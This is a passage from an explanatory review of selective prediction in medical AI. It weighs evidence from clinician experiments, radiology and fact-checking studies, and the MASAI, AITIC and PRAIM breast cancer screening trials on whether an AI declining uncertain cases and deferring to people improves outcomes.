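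The results make deferring to the physicians harder to justify. Suppose MAI-DxO declined 60 of the hard cases, including 30 of its 51 errors. This would be a good selection, since its error rate on those cases would be 50%, about three times its overall rate. But if the physicians were right on 36% of the 60 cases, they would diagnose about 22 correctly, while the AI would have diagnosed 30. Deferring would reduce errors only if the physicians were right on more than half of the declined cases.

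Doctors also cannot be relied on to notice when a case is too hard for them. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Guetta, 2026) describes an Israeli study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals read X-rays. On difficult X-rays, they were right only about 37% of the time but remained very confident. When a system declines a case, an overconfident doctor might decide it wrongly without asking a colleague for help.

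The physicians in Microsoft's study may also differ from the doctors who would take over in practice, because a hospital would normally refer a patient with a very unusual illness to a specialist. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* lists further limits of the emergency cases, which left out patients admitted directly to intensive care. If the record didn't contain the answer to a question, the system that supplied information could invent one. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases in the wider collection and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13, so some of the unreviewed diagnoses may be wrong too. The study measured whether the diagnosis was right, not whether the patient would have received safe treatment. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

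#### Other reasons to involve a doctor

A doctor who takes over a real patient can do things that a written simulation leaves out, such as pressing on a painful abdomen or repeating a test that looks wrong. This could help most when the record is incomplete or misleading, and a model might also decline those cases. If so, a doctor who does worse than the AI on written cases could still be the better choice for these patients. None of the tests described here measures that advantage.

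Accountability is a separate reason to hand cases to a licensed doctor, who can explain a decision to the patient and answer for it to a court or a medical board. Someone also has to find out whether a patient would accept the risks of surgery, even when the diagnosis is certain. But being accountable doesn't make a doctor's diagnosis more accurate. If a hospital hands over cases for this reason alone, and its doctors do worse on them than the AI would, some patients will be misdiagnosed as a result.

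One way to avoid that choice is to let the doctor work from the AI's proposed diagnosis instead of starting again. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a version of AMIE, Google's system for medical conversations. The AI interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. It then sends a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a treatment plan to a primary care physician, who can change them and remains responsible for the decision.

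The researchers compared the AI with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians in 60 simulated consultations. Like the AI, both groups were barred from giving individual advice and had to send their proposals to a supervising physician. The AI did better than either group at taking the history, summarizing the case and proposing diagnoses and plans, and the decisions after the physician's review were also better. Reviewing the AI's work took physicians less time than complete consultations had taken in earlier research.

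The comparison probably underestimates the clinicians because it doesn't reproduce how they normally work, as the researchers acknowledge. It also doesn't test whether the AI can tell which patients need a doctor, because a physician reviews every case. This review avoids the errors a bad threshold would cause, but it saves less of the physicians' time than letting the AI answer some patients alone. It also protects patients only if physicians notice when the proposed diagnosis is wrong.

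## Experiments with clinicians who are told the AI has declined

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 259 hospital clinicians decided cases differently when told that a model had declined to answer, which replays can't show. Hiding wrong predictions kept the clinicians from overtreating patients, but they undertreated patients as often as clinicians who saw the wrong predictions. The figures here come from the revised version of the study, which replaces the August 2025 version, *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*.

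### Undertreatment after an abstention

The cases were 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics and COPD with steroids. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the right diagnoses.

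Each clinician treated nine of these patients in an online survey, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see a deferral message in place of the unreliable scores. A clinician in the second group might see a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD and the deferral message for pneumonia.

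The results for the conditions with unreliable scores were as follows:

| | No AI | Unreliable scores shown | Unreliable scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients with the condition left untreated (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients without the condition treated for it (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores recovered 5 of the 12 percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw them, entirely by reducing overtreatment. At these rates, if 100 patients have a condition and 100 don't, clinicians without AI would leave 31 untreated and treat 40 needlessly, compared with 42 and 41 for clinicians who saw the message. That is a bad result in respiratory failure, where undertreatment may be the more harmful error.

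The AI did help on conditions whose scores stayed visible. Treatment accuracy on these was 76% without AI, 81% when clinicians saw every score and 83% when some others were withheld, so the abstentions don't seem to have worsened decisions elsewhere. Weighting the results by the number of reliable and unreliable scores gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with the unreliable ones withheld. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would choose selective prediction and might not notice the extra untreated patients.

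#### How far to trust the result

The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which 28 of the 135 scores to withhold, and the model was right on only about 10% of those. According to the paper's main text, this removed every wrong prediction. But the appendix reports 91% accuracy for the other 107 scores, which seems to mean that clinicians still saw about ten wrong ones. Even so, this selection was far better than a confidence threshold is likely to produce. A real system would withhold many more correct predictions that could have helped clinicians. The experiment therefore probably tested selective prediction at close to its best, and clinicians still undertreated patients.

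The statistical evidence for undertreatment is moderate. The rise in false negatives from 31% to 42% was significant, but the fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not, and the researchers did not report a test of the difference between 50% and 55%. The results were better for diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had named as their main outcome before collecting data. It was 63% without AI, 53% with the unreliable scores shown and 62% with them withheld. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% when the model declined, but the paper does not mark that rise as significant.

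The researchers also found a fault in the survey, but only after collecting the data. Some clinicians treated a patient without AI and later met the same patient with AI. They might have repeated their earlier answer, which would have hidden some of the AI's effect. The researchers removed the second encounters, reran the analysis and got the same results. They had already excluded 13 people who finished suspiciously fast and did not reply to questions about their medical training.

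Tiredness is unlikely to be the main cause of the later errors, because the same clinicians did better when the scores stayed visible. It could also explain some of the errors, though, since the patients without AI always came first.

#### Why clinicians might undertreat

Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the patient did not have the condition. Before seeing any scores, everyone in that group had to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But people can confirm this and still react differently when they treat a patient.

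Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible scores drew attention away from the hidden one, because people tend to think something is more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure has an explanation for the breathlessness and may stop looking for pneumonia.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Clearer wording or training could help if the message misleads people. If the visible scores distract them, the system may have to hide all of a patient's scores whenever one is too uncertain to show, which would also hide correct ones. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations because it had no group for whom the model hid all the scores.

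The extra undertreatment came mostly from the 181 clinicians who said they had never used a clinical decision support tool in their practice. Their false negative rate rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the model declined. Among the 78 who had used such a tool, it rose only from 35% to 37%. Experience with such tools might therefore solve the problem, but the researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

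The experienced clinicians were also older, more often male, and more often physicians. Being a physician probably did not protect them, because the false negative rate rose by 11 points among physicians and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The survey question is also a loose measure of experience with AI, since decision support includes simple tools such as drug-dose alerts.

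### Wildlife photos

In an earlier experiment, people did better when they knew that the AI had declined. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photos from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI system had deferred on all 80 photos, though the participants did not know that. For some photos they saw a message that the AI had deferred, for some its prediction, for some both and for some neither. The reported averages imply these accuracies:

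| | No prediction shown | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Message that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The researchers think the message made people concentrate harder because it suggested a difficult photo. They did not record how long people looked, so this remains a guess.

Seeing the prediction did harm because it misled people more than it helped them. The researchers had chosen the photos so that the AI was right about half of them. Seeing its prediction without the deferral message raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. People and the AI tended to struggle with the same photos. On photos the AI got right, about 70% of participants' unaided answers already agreed with it, so its prediction could correct only the other 30% or so. On photos it got wrong, only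 45% agreed, so a wrong prediction could change more than half of the answers.

If those effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would help overall only if the AI were right on more than 63% of the deferred photos. The system was right on about 58% of all the photos it deferred, so showing its predictions would still have done slight harm.

This experiment differs from those with clinicians in ways that could explain the opposite results. Each photo had one yes-or-no question, so no other predictions could distract people from the one the AI withheld. The participants were also mostly amateurs with little at stake. Bondi and colleagues report only overall accuracy for each message, so readers cannot tell whether participants shifted towards missing more animals and raising fewer false alarms.

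The two experiments also make different comparisons. Bondi's participants knew they were working with an AI even when they saw no message, whereas Jabbour's clinicians treated their first patients before they had heard of the model. Bondi's photo experiment therefore measures the effect of the message, and Jabbour's clinical experiment measures the effect of adding a system that sometimes declines.

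Bondi and colleagues doubt that their findings will carry over to other tasks or to people with more expertise. They also gave the test to two experts on the Serengeti photos. The message helped both, but the other effects differed somewhat.

Brown and colleagues were particularly concerned about fairness when they studied their auditor models, because clinicians who rely too much on a model will reproduce its accuracy gaps between groups of patients. They conclude that suppressing predictions can improve the joint performance of people and AI. A hospital that wants to use an auditor would still have to find out how its own clinicians interpret a missing prediction.

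### Radiologists who saw every prediction

The usual alternative to hiding doubtful predictions is to show every prediction and let the professional judge. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists read X-rays with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

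The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, even though it used only the X-ray. When radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their own estimates closer to the AI's and took about 4% longer, but on average they were no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

Although the average does not show it, the predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

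#### Counting the same evidence twice

Extra information can't hurt, on average, someone who uses it correctly. To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, the researchers fitted this equation to their estimates:

log odds with AI = b × log evidence from the AI + d × log odds without AI

Odds are another way of writing a probability, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. For someone who perfectly combines their own knowledge with the AI's prediction, b and d are both 1, and the evidence includes only what the AI adds to that knowledge.

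In the best fit, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26 (b) and their own reading a weight of 0.88 (d). They also treated the prediction as independent of their reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

In an invented example, 10% of patients have an opacity, a cloudy patch on the lung. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of an opacity at 20%. The AI detects the same shadow and estimates 40%. Going from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by six, so a radiologist who treated the AI's estimate as new evidence and gave it full weight would go from 20% to 60%. With the weights in the study, the radiologist's estimate rises to 32%. It should have stayed at 20%, because the radiologist had already taken the shadow into account and the AI added no new information.

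The double counting causes the harm. The researchers prove that if radiologists' only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, its predictions would never make their decisions worse, but would help less than they could.

#### Dividing the X-rays

The researchers then calculated who should decide whether an X-ray shows an opacity. When the AI was confident that there was none, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its prediction, and it took none of their time. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without its prediction. A radiologist with AI help was therefore the best choice for only a few X-rays.

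The share of X-rays that should go to radiologists depends on the cost of missing a condition. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost all of them, because a radiologist's reading costs about $10. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without AI help. Errors then cost less than when radiologists decide every case, and the division saves about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

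Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the radiology study, has also argued with the cardiologist Eric Topol for giving AI and doctors separate roles instead of having both work on every case. According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made a stronger claim in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argued that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so adding a person to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. The radiology study supports this only in part. Its AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but the most accurate division of work still gave the radiologists about half the X-rays.

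The researchers calculated this division from the experiment's results but did not test it. They assume radiologists would read an X-ray handed over by the AI just as they read the ones without AI in the experiment. They acknowledge that a handover could change how difficult people expect a case to be, and Jabbour's results suggest that it can also change treatment decisions. The calculation also considers one condition at a time. On a real X-ray, the AI may be sure about one condition and unsure about another, and Jabbour's clinicians undertreated in that situation.

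### Fact-checkers who saw uncertain predictions

Two of the same researchers reached a different conclusion about uncertain predictions in a study of fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked online participants, who could search the web, whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, then a leading model, gave the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements were true.

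In the first round, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. When that probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right half the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. The researchers concluded that the AI should decide the cases where it is confident, and that people should decide the rest after seeing the AI's probability.

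In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) then tested this conclusion on new participants. Their plan, registered before this second round, was to have 2,000 people judge eight statements under each of several policies.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
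| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the average for the statements they get | 74.7% |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| People | Only the average for all statements | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Accuracy was higher when people and the AI divided the statements, but showing people the AI's uncertain probabilities added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The probabilities helped much more when people decided every statement, because then they also saw the confident ones.

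Uncertain predictions probably did no harm here because people and the AI relied on different information. The participants could look things up, while GPT-4o had no web access. Among true statements, and separately among false ones, the participants' unaided judgments were only weakly related to the AI's. An AI probability near 50% therefore gave them little information, but it also didn't repeat evidence they had already counted.

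Their mistakes also differed from the radiologists'. They gave the AI's probability nearly the right weight but were too sure of their own judgment. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight given to the AI would add only 0.1.

Showing predictions also raises the worry that people will stop trying. Participants spent about seven seconds less on a statement when they saw that the AI gave it more than a 75% chance of being true. When the probability was between 25% and 75%, the difference was only about one second. In this task, at least, reduced effort is a weak reason to hide uncertain predictions.

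The choice matters less with a better AI. The researchers combined the first-round results with predictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web, and calculated that accuracy would be 86.4% with the AI alone and 86.7% under the best policy, with people deciding 14% of the statements instead of 46%. If people decided every statement after seeing the AI's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. This calculation assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model produces it. The people were also amateurs, and a specialist who can examine a patient may have more to add.

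### Should a system hide or show its uncertain predictions?

The experiments give different answers:

| Experiment | Predictions in question | Result of showing instead of hiding them |
|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues, wildlife photos | Right on half the photos | Accuracy 2.4 points lower |
| Jabbour and colleagues, respiratory failure | Right about 10% of the time | Accuracy 5 points lower, mostly from more overtreatment |
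| Agarwal and colleagues, X-rays | Probabilities in the middle range | Lower accuracy |
| Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checking | Probabilities from about a third to two-thirds | Accuracy 0.2 points higher, possibly by chance |

Part of the disagreement comes from how accurate the predictions were. Hiding predictions that are wrong nine times out of ten would help, but a hospital can't identify them in advance. It can only hide those with low confidence, and a well-calibrated model's answer to a yes-or-no question is right at least half the time even when its confidence is low. If the model is right on two-thirds of the cases it declines, hiding its answers may cause more errors than it prevents.

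The form of the prediction may matter as well. Bondi's participants saw only a statement that the AI predicted an animal or no animal, without any measure of uncertainty. A probability of 50% shows people that the prediction is uncertain, much as a deferral message does. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists saw probabilities and the uncertain ones still misled them.

Whether to hide an uncertain prediction seems to depend more on what the clinician already knows. When a radiologist and an AI look at the same X-ray, an uncertain prediction is likely to repeat what the radiologist has seen, and the evidence favors hiding it. When the AI has searched a long medical record that the doctor has no time to read, even an uncertain prediction could contain new information. A professional who may later have to justify the decision also has a legal reason to see the prediction.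 The case for hiding it is also weaker if clinicians take a missing prediction as a sign that the patient is well.

A better experiment would use professionals and a realistic rule for declining, which the researchers would set before they looked at the diagnoses. One group of clinicians would work without AI. The others would decide the same declined cases after seeing a deferral message, the message and the AI's probability, or no sign that the AI had been involved. Half of them would also see the AI's confident predictions about the patient's other conditions. The researchers would count missed conditions and needless treatments separately.

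Such an experiment would need about 1,500 decisions about patients with the condition in each version to detect a drop in missed conditions from 40% to 35%. It would probably need more, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike. The clinicians who saw Jabbour's deferral message made only about 490 decisions on withheld scores, including decisions about patients without the condition.

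If clinicians missed more conditions only when they could see other predictions, the hospital should hide all of a patient's predictions whenever one is uncertain. If they missed more when shown the message alone, but not when shown the probability with it, the hospital should include the probability. If they did worse than the group without AI in every version, the hospital would have to weigh that loss against any benefit from the AI's confident predictions.

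## Trials and a national rollout in breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence on whether selective prediction reduces harm comes from breast cancer screening, where researchers have used it in actual screening and followed some of the women for years. Screening programs examine hundreds of thousands of women in much the same way, so researchers have enough cases to compare rare outcomes. Where double reading is standard, a program can give AI part of the work and still have a radiologist look at each mammogram. This allows more cautious testing than is possible in a hospital where only one doctor sees each patient.

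The second reading finds few additional cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 extra readings. If AI could pick out the exams that don't need a second reading, a program could drop most second readings and miss few more cancers, provided the remaining radiologist read as carefully as before.

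### Interval cancers as a measure of harm

Screening programs can also measure what they missed by counting interval cancers. These cancers are usually found because they have begun to cause symptoms, and they tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. A program with fewer of them should therefore prevent some deaths, though none of the studies described here measured deaths. The number of cancers found at screening is a less reliable guide to harm, because AI can raise it through *overdiagnosis*, which means finding tumors that would never have made the woman ill. Overdiagnosis leads to treatment that does her no good.

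Interval cancers occur in fewer than two per 1,000 women in Sweden, so a trial needs about 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to compare rates. Most of these cancers are not the radiologist's fault. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* lists dense breast tissue and tumors with only minor signs among the reasons that screening misses cancers, and other tumors grow between screenings. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram, so even a perfect reader could prevent only about a quarter of them.

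### MASAI

The MASAI trial ran at four screening sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women, after their mammograms, to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. In this region, the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment, so the two readings are not fully independent. A program whose radiologists read independently might lose more by dropping one of them.

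In the AI group, the reading worked as follows:

1. A commercial system called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams at each score.
2. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read exams alone.
3. The radiologists saw the score of every exam. If it was 8 or higher, they read the images once without help and then again with marks on the suspicious spots.
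4. They had instructions to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

A person therefore read every mammogram. A low score removed the second reading, but the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened over the next two years. The figures for recalls and readings come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

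| | AI support (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. The increase in recalls was small enough to be due to chance, and false positives hardly changed.

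#### Were there fewer interval cancers?

The trial's main test was whether AI support was *non-inferior*, meaning here that it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI support narrowly passed. The trial does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cancers among almost 106,000 women could easily be chance. However, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction, and a Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) calls it clinically relevant.

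A reading procedure could also overlook almost twice as many visible cancers and still be within the 20% margin. If a quarter of the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group were visible at screening, the radiologists there overlooked about 23 cancers. A 20% increase would mean about 19 more interval cancers. Nearly all 19 would have been visible at screening, because the way radiologists read mammograms can't affect how many new tumors grow afterwards. This seems unlikely to have happened in MASAI, since the radiologists with AI support found so many more cancers at screening, but programs that use the same margin in their own trials should be aware of the possibility.

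The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. Seventy-five were invasive, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 were larger than two centimeters, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive, not statistically tested.

#### The extra cancers

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but at screening and over the next two years, doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Apart from chance, the remaining 65 must be cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening or that would never have caused harm.

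The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because every additional cancer that screening finds raises sensitivity, even if the cancer is harmless. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, compared with 73.8% in the group screened without AI.

The types of cancer offer some reassurance about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were *in situ*, which means the abnormal cells had not grown into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never do, but Hernström and colleagues report that about half of the additional ones were high grade, the kind most likely to become invasive, and that there was no increase in the lowest grade. The next screening round should provide better evidence, because radiologists should find fewer cancers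 in the AI group if the AI mostly brought diagnoses forward.

The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. The machine could matter a great deal, since in the Swiss replay by Blum and colleagues, the best threshold for one machine could be twice that for another.

### AITIC

A Spanish trial called AITIC tested an AI strategy that, unlike MASAI's, counted exams scored as low risk as normal without any radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the remaining exams with AI support. The trial used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports results for 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024.

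Every woman also had standard double reading. In this *paired* design, researchers apply both strategies to the same women and compare the results.

| | Double reading | AI strategy | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | 15.2% more |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | 14.8% more |
| Radiologists' workload | | | 63.6% less |

The recall rate failed its non-inferiority test, so the researchers could not rule out an unacceptable increase. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the correct recall rates but says they passed the test.

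The failure is less damaging than it sounds, because the additional recalls found cancer about as often as the ordinary ones. The percentages imply that the AI strategy recalled about 220 more women than double reading and found about 30 more cancers, or roughly seven more recalls for each additional cancer. Double reading recalled between seven and eight women for each cancer it found. A program might well accept the additional recalls, but it would need the staff to examine these women, which would use up some of the time saved on reading.

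#### What a paired design can show

A paired trial needs far fewer women than one that compares separate groups, because differences between the women can't affect the result. The 15% rise in detection in AITIC was clearly statistically significant, while a 20% rise in the early results from MASAI, among some 80,000 women, fell just short of significance.

No woman's health depended on the AI strategy alone. If the AI cleared a woman with cancer, two radiologists still read her mammogram and could recall her. That made the trial safe to run, but it also means that interval cancers can't be used to tell which strategy misses more cancers. A cancer that only the standard readers found was treated, so it could not become an interval cancer, and a cancer that both strategies missed counts against both. The trial can compare what each strategy found, but not what would have happened to women screened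 with only one of them.

The rise in detection is also a net figure. As a hypothetical example, suppose the AI cleared 10 women whose cancers standard readers would have found, while its marks helped radiologists find 40 other cancers they would have missed. Detection would rise by 30, and a program might conclude that leaving exams unread was harmless, even though 10 women had missed an early diagnosis. The program would have done better to keep the marks and have someone read the low-risk exams too.

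Some of the women had *digital breast tomosynthesis*, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. With ordinary digital mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, detection and recall rates stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%. Perhaps radiologists already see most of what the AI can point out in a three-dimensional image. If so, the tomosynthesis results better show the effect of letting the AI clear exams, because fewer extra detections would offset any cancers missed in the cleared exams.

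### PRAIM

After the replay by Leibig and colleagues gave promising results, 12 screening sites in Germany introduced the decision-referral system between July 2021 and February 2023 as part of PRAIM, a much larger study. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann and colleagues analyzed the exams of 461,818 women, which were taken on machines from five manufacturers and read by 119 radiologists.

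The AI acts on an exam only when it is confident, and it does so in two ways:

- It puts a "normal" tag on exams that it considers very unlikely to show cancer. The radiologist sees the tag in the list of exams to read.
- It shows a "safety net" alert when a radiologist has called a highly suspicious exam normal. The alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can accept or reject it.

On all other exams, radiologists get no prediction. The late alert makes it harder for them to rely on the AI because they have already committed to an answer, but the tag has no such safeguard. Two radiologists still read each exam.

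An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI software. In 152,970 of the 260,739 exams in this group, only one radiologist used it. The other 201,079 exams formed the comparison group. After statistical correction, radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the comparison group. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

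The extra cancers give more cause for concern about overdiagnosis than those in MASAI. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, making up more than half of the increase. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance, and radiologists in the AI group found slightly fewer invasive cancers of the highest grade. Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to judge how many of the additional diagnoses helped the women.

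#### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM was not randomized. Radiologists decided exam by exam whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read exams tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, which the researchers had not expected. The old software had features that helped with difficult images, such as zooming in on all four images at once, and made it easier to share notes with colleagues who did not use the AI. The switch moved women with cancer into the comparison group.

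To see how serious this could be, suppose a pair of radiologists reads 1,000 exams tagged normal, none of which shows cancer, and 1,000 others, 15 of which show cancer. They find all 15 cancers with or without the AI.

| | Read with AI | Weight | Read without AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 800 exams, no cancers | 0.2 | 200 exams, no cancers | 0.8 |
| Not tagged | 400 exams, 6 cancers | 0.6 | 600 exams, 9 cancers | 0.4 |

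A simple count gives 5 cancers per 1,000 exams with AI and 11 without, so the AI appears to have more than halved detection even though it had no effect in this example. To correct for this, the researchers used *overlap weighting*, which weights each exam by the chance that a similar exam would have ended up in the other group. These radiologists used the AI for 80% of the tagged exams, so a tagged exam read with AI counts as 0.2 of an exam and one read without it as 0.8. After weighting, each group in the example has the equivalent of 160 tagged exams and 240 others, with 3.6 cancers, or 9 per 1,000.

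The main results of PRAIM depend heavily on this correction. Before it, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the comparison group had 6.0. The AI group also had a 16% higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 women compared with 38.4. The switching can't explain that gap, because it moved women who were unlikely to need a recall into the AI group. A more plausible reason is that the radiologists who used the AI most tended to recall more women, which the weighting also takes into account.

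Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan after radiologists and Vara told them about the switching. Vara makes the system and employed some of the study's authors. The researchers chose the new method by testing several on simulated data. Adding the women's age, breast density and screening history to the analysis did not change the result. They also analyzed a pretend intervention that should have had no effect, and found a 0.8% difference in detection. But the confidence interval ran from 10% lower detection to 12% higher, so the check could have missed a fairly large bias.

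The weighting corrects only for factors the researchers recorded. If a radiologist opened an untagged exam with the AI software, saw something suspicious and switched to the old software to zoom in, the weighting would not remove the resulting bias, which would make the AI look less helpful than it was. Some radiologists in the comparison group had also seen the AI's tags before they switched, so not all of these exams were free of its influence. A randomized trial avoids such problems, so MASAI's results deserve more weight, even though PRAIM included more than four times as many women.

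### Separating abstention from help with detection

In all of these studies, the AI reduced or could have reduced the reading of exams that looked normal, and it also helped radiologists find cancers in other exams. Only the reduced reading supports the case for selective prediction, because a screening program could give radiologists the AI's marks and alerts while still having two of them read every exam.

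PRAIM comes closest to separating the two, because the researchers counted what followed each tag and alert in the AI group. The safety net produced 2,233 alerts on exams that a radiologist had just called normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 14% of all women recalled in the AI group. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts also correctly flagged cancer.

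Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may overstate the effect, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them. Still, the 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, compared with an estimated total gain of 1.0, so most of the increase in detection seems to come from the alerts.

To evaluate the tags, the researchers analyzed what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. Radiologists found 20 cancers in those exams, and the researchers counted all 20 as missed.

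| Compared with double reading without AI | Two radiologists read every exam | Nobody reads the tagged exams |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 17.6% more | 16.7% more |
| Women recalled | 2.5% fewer | 15.0% fewer |
| Consensus conferences | 1.4% more | 19.4% fewer |
| Exams that need no reading | None | 56.7% |

Leaving the tagged exams unread would have meant missing few of the additional cancers and avoiding many recalls. But this result is calculated, since two radiologists actually read every tagged exam. It also can't include cancers that both radiologists missed in those exams.

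The two jobs are harder to separate in MASAI, because no group in the trial had fewer readings without the marks, or the marks without fewer readings. On the pooled estimate that Lång and colleagues cite, dropping the second reader for everyone would have lost about 23 cancers in the AI group. The radiologists found 76 more, so the help with detection presumably outweighed any loss by a wide margin. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told AuntMinnie that her team is now running the same AI on the exams from the double-reading group, which will let them compare how radiologists did on low-scoring exams with and without AI support.

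### What a radiologist adds to a low-scoring exam

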